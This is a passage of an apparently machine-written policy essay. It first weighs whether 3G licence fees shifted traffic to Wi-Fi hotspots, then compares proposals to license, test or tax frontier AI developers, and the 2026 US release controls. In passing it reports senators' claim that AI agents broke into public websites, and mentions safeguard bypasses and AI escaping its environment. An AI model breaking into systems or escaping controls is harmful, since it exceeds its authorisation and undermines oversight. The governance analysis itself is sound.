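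These rules may also explain the timing. European hotspots increased from 269 at the end of 2001 to 1,150 at the end of 2002, according to the research firm IDC, which attributed the growth partly to the rule changes (InternetNews' *Hotspots Hot In Europe*). 3G failed to appear that year, but it was also the year that Britain and France let businesses run hotspots.

### Hotspots per head

If the fees sent data to Wi-Fi, hotspots should have been most common where fees were highest. The hotspot counts below come from JiWire, which compiled a hotspot directory, and were reported in *Wireless web reaches out in 2004* (Twist, 2004). The last column divides each count by the country's 2003 population.

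| Country | 3G fee per head | Hotspots, December 2003 | Hotspots per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | €634 | 3,649 | 61 |
| Germany | €615 | 702 | 9 |
| Austria | €101 | 364 | 45 |
| France | €21 | 358 | 6 |
| Sweden | None | 435 | 49 |
| Japan | None | 954 | 7 |
| United States | No comparable sale in 2000 | 12,772 | 44 |

Britain and Germany charged almost the same fees, yet Britain had seven times as many hotspots per head. Sweden, which charged nothing, was well ahead of Germany. Finland, which also gave its licences away, did not make JiWire's top ten, but we can infer little from its absence because the list ranked countries by total hotspots. Finland would have needed about 69 hotspots per million people, a higher density than Britain's, to displace France from tenth place. The small countries that did make the list are therefore likely to be unusually well supplied.

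Computerwoche's *Global Wi-Fi hot spots top 100,000* reports another JiWire count from about two years later. Britain had about 209 hotspots per million people, Switzerland 174, Germany 104, France 62 and Italy 30. Switzerland had sold its 3G licences for €20 a head. Italy had charged ten times as much and had about a sixth as many hotspots per head. It had also kept public Wi-Fi closed for longer than most of its neighbours.

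The hotspot counts are unreliable. In August 2003 the research firm Gartner expected Britain to have 4,100 hotspots by the end of the year, or 27% of Europe's total, and Germany to have 23%, according to *UK Wi-Fi Access Leads Europe* (MarkJ, 2003). That implies about 3,500 hotspots in Germany, five times JiWire's figure. If Gartner was right, Germany had roughly as many per head as Austria and Sweden. The gap between Britain and Germany would be much smaller, but the two countries with expensive licences still would not both be ahead of Sweden.

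Early Wi-Fi growth in the Nordic countries is also hard to attribute to 3G licence fees. The Swedish operator Telia launched a Wi-Fi service called HomeRun in about 2000. At the end of 2002, HomeRun ran 41% of Europe's hotspots, most of them in the Nordic region. The delay to 3G may have helped HomeRun, but 3G was late in Sweden and Finland even though neither country charged a licence fee.

In the United States, operators could upgrade on frequencies they already held, and Wi-Fi hotspots spread through cafés and airports without a 3G auction. But mobile data was slow there too. Verizon promised an average of 40 to 60 kilobits per second on the service it launched in January 2002, so poor mobile data may still have helped Wi-Fi there. Japan is better evidence for that idea, since it had 3G from October 2001 and few hotspots in 2003. However, Japanese customers already liked using the internet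 on their phones, and 17 million people subscribed to i-mode, NTT DoCoMo's mobile internet service, before 3G opened.

### Substitutes or complements

Two services are substitutes if people use more of one when the other becomes dearer, and complements if they use less of it. Economists measure this with the cross-price elasticity:

ε = (% change in Wi-Fi use) / (% change in the price of 3G)

If ε is positive, 3G and Wi-Fi are substitutes. The fees could have sent data to Wi-Fi only if ε was positive and the fees delayed 3G or raised its price. A delay works like a very high price because nobody can buy the service. If ε was negative, a delay to 3G would have held Wi-Fi back. No estimate of ε for the early 2000s seems to exist, so the evidence comes from what each technology could do.

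Lehr and McKnight compare 3G with Wi-Fi. A 3G base station could serve users several kilometres away and pass a call to the next station while the caller drove along a motorway. In practice, 3G would probably deliver around 100 kilobits per second. Wi-Fi offered 11 megabits per second within about 100 metres and was not designed to hand over fast-moving users. The first 3G devices were likely to be phones, whereas people used Wi-Fi with computers. Computerworld's *Debunking hot spot hype* likens relying on hotspots to giving up a mobile phone for pay phones.

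Yet Lehr and McKnight also argue that users don't care which technology carries their data. A business traveller with a laptop in an airport lounge could use either 3G or Wi-Fi, and Vodafone aimed at such customers when it launched 3G in Britain with a laptop card. Wi-Fi could also attract new competitors because a company could start without a licence or a national network. They conclude that 3G and Wi-Fi would compete to some extent, but that the most successful mass-market services would combine them. They attribute the slow arrival of 3G partly to high licence costs, along with a lack of handsets, rising estimates of construction costs and weaker revenue prospects.

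People who could have used either service did not use hotspots much. The research firm In-Stat surveyed users in 2003, when there were about 40,000 hotspots worldwide. Half of the respondents had used hotspots, but most used them fewer than six times a year everywhere except in hotels, according to The Wire Report's *RoW International Short Takes* (2003). An analyst quoted by Twist said that only 6% of people online in America had ever tried public Wi-Fi.

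### Mobile operators and their hotspots

Many users who moved from a mobile network to a hotspot stayed with a mobile company. Deutsche Telekom had bought 3G licences in both Britain and Germany. Its American subsidiary acquired MobileStar's hotspots out of bankruptcy and planned to offer Wi-Fi in more than 70% of Starbucks' cafés in North America. In Denmark, the operator TDC hired Ericsson to link Wi-Fi to its mobile network so that customers could log in with their phones' SIM cards. By 2004 the American operators Sprint and AT&T Wireless had agreed to let their customers use each other's hotspots at several airports, according to InternetNews' *Hotspot Hits for April 23, 2004* (2004).

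Twist quotes the same analyst as saying that British mobile operators were slower to move into Wi-Fi than Orange in France, Swisscom in Switzerland and T-Mobile in Germany. Germany's 3G fees were nearly as high as Britain's, but France's and Switzerland's were low. If the fees had pushed operators into Wi-Fi, the British ones should have been among the keenest.

The most plausible link between the fees and British hotspots is BT, which separated from its mobile business in 2001 while trying to reduce its debts. About a third of its debt that March came from 3G licences. In 2002, as a fixed-line company, it planned up to 4,000 hotspots by 2004. A Gartner analyst suggested in Computing's *Wireless LANs go public* that other fixed-line companies that had spun off their mobile arms might also see hotspots as a way back into mobile services. By January 2004 BT had 1,700 hotspots, equal to almost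 half of JiWire's count for Britain. The licence fees may therefore have contributed to Britain's lead. But BT also owned the phone lines that connect hotspots to the internet, so it had a good reason to build them regardless of the fees. O2, the mobile business it had given up, was also planning hotspots.

As smartphones spread, operators moved traffic from their masts to Wi-Fi, a practice called offloading. A phone on Wi-Fi sends its data through a fixed line, which leaves room on the mobile network for other users. *Spectrum Policy Deserves Better Than Buzzwords*, from the Institute for Policy Innovation, an American think tank, says 80% to 90% of mobile data travels over Wi-Fi. The institute opposes taking the 6 GHz band away from Wi-Fi, but the figure is plausible because people use their phones so much at home and at work.

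By the sunk-cost argument, a fee paid in 2000 gives an operator no reason to offload traffic to Wi-Fi later. The price of additional spectrum does give it a reason. An operator that runs out of capacity can buy more frequencies, build more masts or send customers to Wi-Fi, and expensive new licences make Wi-Fi more attractive. Today's spectrum prices could therefore move some traffic to Wi-Fi even if the 3G fees moved none.

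### The size of any displacement

No study seems to have compared the growth of hotspots with 3G fees across countries. The research on the 3G auctions covers prices, launch dates, take-up and revenue, but not Wi-Fi.

For Britain in 2003, a rough upper limit is possible. Gartner expected 456,000 people there to use hotspots that year, and In-Stat's users spent an average of $12.10 a month, so total spending would have been

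456,000 × $12.10 × 12 ≈ $66 million

or about £40 million. This is less than 2% of the £2.2 billion a year that the British 3G licences cost when spread over their term. Even if all of that money would otherwise have gone to 3G, and the fees were the only reason that 3G was late, they displaced very little paid use at public hotspots that year. In-Stat's users may have spent less than British ones, but British spending would have had to be many times higher to change the conclusion. The calculation leaves out free hotspots and private networks, though people mostly used private networks for jobs that 3G could not have done as well.

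Wi-Fi's small early advantage could have grown. Laptop makers might have built in Wi-Fi partly because 3G cards were not yet on sale, and then kept doing so. But Apple had started the trend in 1999, when operators still expected to open 3G networks on time.

A proper test would need yearly hotspot counts from a single source for each country, starting before the auctions, and some measure of how much data the hotspots carried. It would also have to account for when each government permitted public hotspots and how many broadband lines each country had, since a hotspot needs one. Even then, the effect of the fees would be hard to isolate, because western Europe has fewer than twenty countries and several of them changed their Wi-Fi rules in the same two years that their 3G networks were late.

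## The case for licensing frontier AI developers

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. That July Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies set out the reasoning in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They called for safety standards, a duty to report to the government and a means of enforcement, for which they suggested licences. But in May 2025 Altman told senators that it would be disastrous if companies needed the government's approval to release a model. Campaigners still argue for licences, and some senators and OpenAI's rival Anthropic now support weaker controls on release.

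### Permission before the harm

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for acting early. A model can have dangerous abilities that its developer discovers only once people are using it. Determined users often get round the safeguards. And a model can spread quickly, because its weights are a file that someone can publish or steal. A government that waits for proof of harm may no longer be able to withdraw the model.

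The law usually deters harm by threatening to make the culprit pay, but the threat is weak if the harm exceeds everything the culprit owns. Suppose releasing a model would bring $5 billion in benefits, all to a developer worth $100 billion, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, say by helping someone start a pandemic. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice the benefit. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, which makes its expected loss only $0.1 billion, so it releases the model.

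If a test before release had a 1 in 5 chance of catching the danger, it would cut the expected damage by $2 billion, enough to justify some delay. A test with a 1 in 1,000 chance would cut the expected damage by $10 million and might not be worth the delay. So the case for licensing depends on how good the tests are as well as how large the harm could be.

Supporters add that few companies would need a licence. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected regulators to deal with five to ten of the world's biggest companies, each training a frontier model once or twice a year. Training on this scale takes enormous data centres and scarce chips, which are hard to hide, and a government could deny the chips to a company that refused oversight. Belfield warned that the case would be much weaker if progress came to depend less on computation. The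 *International AI Safety Report 2026* has since found a shift in that direction, which makes computation a less reliable trigger for licensing. But the leading group is still small. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having a clear lead.

Supporters disagree about whether developers should need permission before training a model or before releasing it. Officials deciding on a training run have no finished model to test and must rely on forecasts. Before release they can test the model, but by then thieves may have copied it and the company may be using it in-house. Belfield suggested phasing in both requirements. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a structured argument that it was safe, and eventually need approval,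 as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Regulators could eventually decide on releases too, using independent tests.

### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, goes further than most proposals in its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It would turn each country's AI safety institute, which now mostly studies and tests models, into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence.

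A developer would need a training licence before starting any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that much compute, according to Belfield. The applicant would have to present detailed plans for reducing the risks, in line with what companies promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and explain how it would shut down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous.

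Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were, so that nobody could train a large model in secret. At that speed, a 10²⁵ FLOP run takes

10²⁵ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds

or a little over three years. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type in AI data centres, reach 10¹⁷ operations per second. The compute licence would therefore extend to many universities and small cloud companies, far beyond the handful of firms that make licensing look manageable.

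The application licence is for companies that build products on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

An AI Safety Board, advised by scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model or an application. In ControlAI's version for Britain, the regulator would be the existing AI Security Institute, under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

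A developer that failed to get a training licence could not start the run. Even a licensed developer would have to obey four prohibitions, which would also apply to models below the threshold:

- No system may surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- No system may lack a safety case, a robust argument that it will not use its dangerous capabilities.
- No system may be able to escape its designated environment, and the regulator may also forbid outside access that the developer has authorised.
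- No system may improve or develop other AI systems.

If a developer broke a prohibition, the regulator could revoke its licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. The scheme is partly a ban, because no licence would permit superintelligence, however good the applicant's plans. The last prohibition would also affect current practice. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a policy blueprint from June 2026, reports early signs that AI is speeding up AI development.

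ControlAI sets no deadline for the regulator's decisions and gives applicants no right of appeal. A law would need both, since a regulator could otherwise stop a training run by never replying, without having to justify a refusal.

### Compulsory tests and a power to block

In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to let the Department of Energy test the models, and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The department would attack the models as a hostile user might and look for signs that people could lose control of them. A developer that refused could not release its model, even as open source,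 and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

The bill would require developers to take part in the tests in order to release a model, but it sets no pass mark, so a developer that co-operated fully could apparently release a model that did badly. The bill could still lead to licensing later, because the department would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days, including licensing requirements. It would also have to draw up options for nationalisation in case superintelligence looked likely. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

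In June 2026 Anthropic proposed rules that would let the government block an AI model. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based the idea on the Federal Aviation Administration, since aircraft must pass technical inspections before they fly. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development (Anthropic 2026). These developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results and have an independent evaluator review their overall assessment of the risks.

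Anthropic offers several ways to give a government agency power over model releases. In one, the agency could act only if the developer had skipped a required step, if the evaluator was unqualified or biased, or lacked enough time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the company, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. It might have to ask a court to impose any of these penalties.

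Anthropic's plan is weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. An aircraft maker must obtain a certificate before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of plane, whereas under the plan a developer could release a model unless somebody stopped it. The plan mentions licences only for the evaluators.

OpenAI's blueprint would also require a pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. But in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline.

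| Proposal | Trigger | Before training | Before release | If officials find the model dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence | Continuing duty to obey prohibitions | They can order a shutdown |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing | Government tests | They report the risk to the developer and Congress |
| Anthropic | 10²⁵ FLOP and large revenue or spending | Nothing | Company tests, with regular outside reviews | They may block it if the published assessments found the danger |
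| OpenAI | Undefined | Nothing | Government tests | They cannot block it |

### The American release controls of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the US government began to rethink its hands-off approach to AI. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). It told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and officials would help choose those partners. The order stated that nothing in the section setting out this scheme authorised a compulsory licence.

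Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

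The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards. It called these bypasses minor and said other companies' models had them too. According to LBC, Anthropic complained that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely legal basis. The law lets the Commerce Department inform a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. If Just Security is right, Anthropic needed a government licence to serve foreign users, ten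 days after the president had disclaimed any such requirement in an order. This probably didn't contradict the order in law, because the disclaimer covered only its own section and the order left the departments' existing powers alone, though the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it a stark contradiction.

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI opened a limited preview the next day and confirmed that it had done so at the government's request. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*,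 officials would approve customers case by case, but their criteria were unclear. Although OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, it described the arrangement as voluntary.

Both restrictions were short. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, after 18 days and a review of the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The White House cleared GPT-5.6 in early July after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI scheduled the full launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

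In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework required by the June order but did not publish it. In September Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill, arguing that AI agents had been breaking into public websites and that the industry could not be left to test itself (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and the Speaker of the House warned against smothering innovation. Three other senators, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

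That same day AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. In December the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum internal standards by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that these promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

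### Favouritism and secrecy

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created a de facto licensing system without authority from Congress and almost entirely in secret. Officials could give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other, or approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back a competitor's. Both examples are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security notes that nobody knew why the Commerce Department had singled out Anthropic's models, and that some people suspected the company was being targeted. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later make that suspicion less convincing, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

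Economists had a similar complaint about beauty contests for radio licences. Binmore and Klemperer argued that officials struggle to define good criteria and judge applicants by them, so the contests are slow and opaque, and look like favouritism even if the officials are honest. They preferred auctions, partly because a bidder has to back its business plan with its own money. But auctions are no help in awarding safety licences, since the company willing to pay most may have the most dangerous model.

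An AI regulator would have one advantage over officials who awarded spectrum licences by beauty contest, because it could approve every safe model. Spectrum is scarce, so licensing one company meant refusing another. Favouritism would still help a company's rivals, because delaying its best model by a few weeks would give them time to win over its customers.

Radio regulators also limited their own discretion by using measurable standards. A laboratory can check whether a router exceeds its power limit, and the result doesn't depend on who made the router. AI regulators could do the same only for dangers they know how to measure. They may also have to keep some tests secret, because publishing a test for hacking or weapons skills could help people who want to misuse those skills.

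The usual reply is that favouritism is a reason to define and limit the power in law. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the government may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants any restriction to come with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a chance for Congress to overrule it. In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also supported a power to block unsafe releases, provided it was governed by a transparent and fair law. Its June proposal would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and would let developers challenge penalties quickly in court. Such rules would have helped in June, when the government did not publish its order. But a court can correct an unfair decision only if it can tell what a fair one would have been, and that again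 requires agreed tests.

### Protection of incumbents

A licence can keep rivals out and so earn established companies a rent, which is profit above the normal return. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it entered the frontier. The harm depends on where the threshold is and who pays for the tests, and the blueprint does not settle either question.

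Belfield's reply is that compliance would cost little compared with training a frontier model. Gruber's model of the mobile market gives a rough idea of the effect. With customers spending 100 and a network costing 2.5, a licence fee of 3.75 cut the number of viable firms from six to four. If safety checks instead add 5% to the cost of entry, there is room for

√(100/2.625) ≈ 6.2

which is still six in practice.

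The risk of refusal could matter more than the paperwork. Suppose a start-up must spend $1 billion on a model before learning whether it may release it, and its investors see a one in five chance of refusal. For them to break even on average, the model must earn $1.25 billion if approved. A company with a good record might face a much lower chance of refusal. A training licence puts newcomers at less risk, because the refusal comes before they have spent most of the money.

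Anthropic's proposal exempts developers below its revenue and spending limits, so a start-up would have time to grow before the rules applied. ControlAI's proposal is harder to defend against this objection because its compute and application licences would burden many small companies that will never train a frontier model.

Large developers may also shape the standards. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI and the companies it evaluates would work out together how to measure the most serious risks. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party, and recommends public consultation and a stated reason for each change. But open procedures can also serve incumbents, as Wi-Fi's rival HomeRF found at the FCC.

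### Scarce official expertise

Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. There is also no profession of certified assessors yet, and Khan expects building one to take years. Anthropic admits that independent evaluation is immature. It suggests funding evaluators from a common pool and assigning them to developers at random in high-stakes cases, so that companies can't choose lenient ones.

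Supporters of licensing reply that the workload is small. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and thinks the government might assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. Five companies each training two models a year would need only ten training licences a year. But companies release models more often than they train them, and keep changing them after release. GPT-5.6 alone came in three versions. Officials cleared it within two weeks of the preview, but outsiders don't know what they tested, so can't judge whether the review was thorough.

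Even good tests before release would miss some dangers. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Biometric Update, wants companies to report incidents after release so that the government can learn from them. Anthropic's proposal would give them 15 days to report a serious one. Reporting would help when small failures give warning of bigger ones, but not when the first failure is already catastrophic, which is the case licensing is meant to prevent.

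The proposals also differ in who is affected when officials are short of staff. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model once CAISI's deadline had passed, even if testing was unfinished, so the public would bear the risk. Under ControlAI's scheme, a developer without a licence would have to wait however long the regulator took, which would give developers more reason to train their models elsewhere.

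## The case for fees and tradable permits on AI computing

A government could charge developers for computing instead of making them ask permission to use it. A developer could then start training as soon as it paid, without waiting for officials to judge its plans. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to make companies take account of the harm they do to others, to compensate the people who are harmed, and to pay for oversight.

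### The appeal of a price

Economists call a tax that makes people pay for harm to outsiders a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who made the case for such taxes in 1920. The developer in the last section would gain $5 billion by releasing a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. A charge equal to the expected damage, $10 billion, would stop the release. If the developer could cut the risk by 80% by spending $1 billion on safeguards, its charge would fall to $2 billion. It would then add the safeguards and release the model, for a net gain of $2 billion. Officials would not have to tell it which safeguards to use.

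But they would have to know that the risk was 1 in 1,000. Most proposals avoid this problem by charging for something easier to count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that developers can estimate training computation before they build a model, and that data centres can verify it. But the report finds that training computation predicts risk poorly, partly because it leaves out how widely people will use the model. A charge on computation therefore needs little official judgement, but a developer can't reduce the charge by making its model safer.

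A tax also has practical advantages. Governments already have tax inspectors, and companies already have accountants. In the United States, Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes in the Senate. The money would also help oversight. Faivre and Cen report that CAISI, the government's AI testing body, was due to get at most $10 million in 2026. Five developers paying $20 million each would raise ten times that, and $20 million is about 0.03% of a year's revenue for Anthropic. A fee can therefore be tiny if it only has to fund oversight, but it has to be large enough for developers to notice if it is meant to change what they do.

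### Permits, allowances and a data tax

Christoph's tradable permits for high-stakes training runs would bring safety back into the price. A regulator would auction them under a cap, and independent evaluations would determine a risk multiplier for each developer:

permits needed = risk multiplier × computation

Suppose a permit covers 10²⁴ FLOP and sells for $1 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $100 million in permits at a multiplier of 1, $130 million at 1.3 and $70 million at 0.7. A developer with a multiplier of 1.3 would spend up to $60 million on safeguards that lowered it to 0.7. The regulator would rely on random audits and rising penalties instead of watching every run. If it audited one run in four, the penalty for evading a $100 million bill would have to exceed $400 million to make cheating unprofitable.

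The multiplier depends on the same immature evaluation methods as a safety licence, and mistakes in it would change how much training the cap allows. A thousand permits allow 10²⁷ FLOP of training at an average multiplier of 1, and twice as much at 0.5. If evaluators overrated everyone's safeguards, the scheme would let developers take more risk in total.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a scheme to save energy and help smaller companies compete, rather than to prevent catastrophes. It covers running models for consumers but not training them, because they think a cap on development would be harsh and damage research. Running models also takes a lot of computation. They estimate that OpenAI answers 2.5 billion prompts a day at about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP each, or roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, not far below what it takes to train a leading model.

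Each large company would receive free allowances every year, according to the formula

A = O × B × C

Here O is the company's output, measured in FLOP, and B is a benchmark for how much electricity a FLOP should take. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator can raise or lower for a particular company. Suppose two companies do the same amount of computing and get 100 allowances each. One uses 20% less electricity than the benchmark and can sell 20 allowances, while the other uses 20% more and has to buy 20.

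Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would do less computing under such a scheme. In their model, a company that uses x FLOP suffers a loss of x⁻ᵏ from its AI's errors, which shrinks as x grows, and pays a for each FLOP. Its best choice is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If a developer can trade allowances at a price of b per FLOP, each FLOP costs it a + b instead of a, because it could have sold every allowance it uses. With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, its computing falls from 10 units to 5.

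The proof treats the number of free allowances as fixed, but under the formula it grows with the company's own computing. Writing E for the electricity that the company needs per FLOP, the true cost of one more FLOP is

a + b(1 − BC/E)

For a company at the benchmark, with C = 1, the second term is zero, so it would go back to using 10 units. A company that needs 20% less electricity than the benchmark would use 20 units, because each extra FLOP would earn it allowances to sell. Basing allowances on past output, as the EU does for carbon with a two-year average, would delay this reward but not remove it. The scheme would encourage companies to use less electricity per FLOP, but it would not cap their computing.

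In about 2023, Sammet and Wale proposed a tax on training, to slow progress towards AI that can match people at most tasks. Its simplest form is

tax = λ × parameters × bytes of training data

where λ sets the rate and small models are exempt. Their example sets λ so that a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, their figures for the first ChatGPT, would owe $1 billion, about 200 times what its training cost. At that rate, a model with a million parameters and 10 gigabytes of data would owe about a dollar, so the tax would spare most medical and scientific models. Since training computation also grows with parameters times data, this is close to a tax on computation.

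Anyone who trained an existing model further would pay tax on the new data, so developers could not avoid the tax by training in small steps. Data centres would have to keep logs of what their chips had processed, and the law would treat switching off the logs as serious tax evasion. Sammet and Wale admit that companies that had already trained large models would gain an advantage, because the tax would not apply to past training.

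Even the amount of data is open to dispute. Faivre and Cen say that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 learned from about 240 billion tokens, or roughly one terabyte of text. The 45 terabytes probably include raw text that OpenAI filtered out before training. Counting only the text the model learned from would cut the tax from $1 billion to about $21 million. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that such rules need clear accounting standards that are hard to game and don't discourage developers from managing risks.

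| Proposal | Who pays | On what quantity | What enforcement depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Developers of high-stakes models | Training computation, weighted by risk | Metered computing, reliable evaluators and random audits |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Large companies that exceed their free allowance | Electricity for running models | Honest figures for FLOP and electricity, and harsh penalties |
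| Sammet and Wale | Anyone who trains a large model | Parameters times training data | Logs from every data centre, perhaps with an international body |

### Where the comparison with carbon fails

Christoph takes the idea of tradable permits from the EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005. Governments handed out too many permits at first, and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by about 47%.

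Trading permits for computation could increase the danger from AI without breaching the cap, if one developer buys up many of them. Ten training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP need as many permits as one run of 10²⁶, but the single large run may produce a far more capable and dangerous model. Carbon trading doesn't carry this risk, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. Christoph accepts that computation is not itself a harm, and wants permits to work alongside evaluations and incident reports.

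A reader who commented on Sammet and Wale's proposal made a related objection. A tax suits motorists because millions of them each do a little damage, but in AI the first company to reach a new level of capability creates most of the risk. The commenter guessed that fewer than five companies had a realistic chance of being first, and thought it simpler to make them ask an international body for permission.

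This objection is convincing for catastrophic risks. A price leaves each company free to do as much harm as it will pay for, which is unacceptable if one mistake could be disastrous. Faivre and Cen also worry that companies would treat the tax as permission to carry on, and they give unsafe AI development as an example of a harm that money may not undo. A price makes more sense for harms that build up with use, such as the strain that data centres put on the electricity grid. Virginia's legislature has approved a tax on the electricity data centres use.

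### Flat fees and charges on use

American proposals for charging AI companies differ in whether a company pays once or each time it does something. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, with the shares going into a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). By the sunk-cost argument, this tax should not change what the companies do afterwards. They would pay in shares, so they would not have to borrow as the 3G bidders did. But investors might put less money into AI if they feared a second tax.

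By contrast, the bill described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) would charge for each token and so make every answer from a model more expensive. Permits for training would also add to the cost of each unit of computation. Charging per unit suits computing because developers buy it continually. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) points out that spectrum sales since 1994 have come to hundreds of billions of dollars, but that nearly all of that money was spent just once. None of the 34 options in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) is a tradable permit for computing.

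The type of charge matters most to small companies. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is a rate of $68 billion a year, so a flat annual fee of $1 billion would take about 1.5% of its revenue. The same fee would be five times the revenue of a newcomer that takes in $200 million a year.

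A percentage charge on computing would spread the burden more evenly. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, or 58% of its revenue, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). At that rate, a 2.5% charge would raise about $1 billion a year from it. The table compares this with what two newcomers would pay, one that spends the same share of its revenue on computing and one that spends $1 billion a year because it is training its first frontier model.

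| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly spending on computing | $1 billion flat fee, as share of revenue | 2.5% charge, as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate | $68 billion | $39.6 billion | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Newcomer with similar proportions | $200 million | $116 million | 500% | 1.5% |
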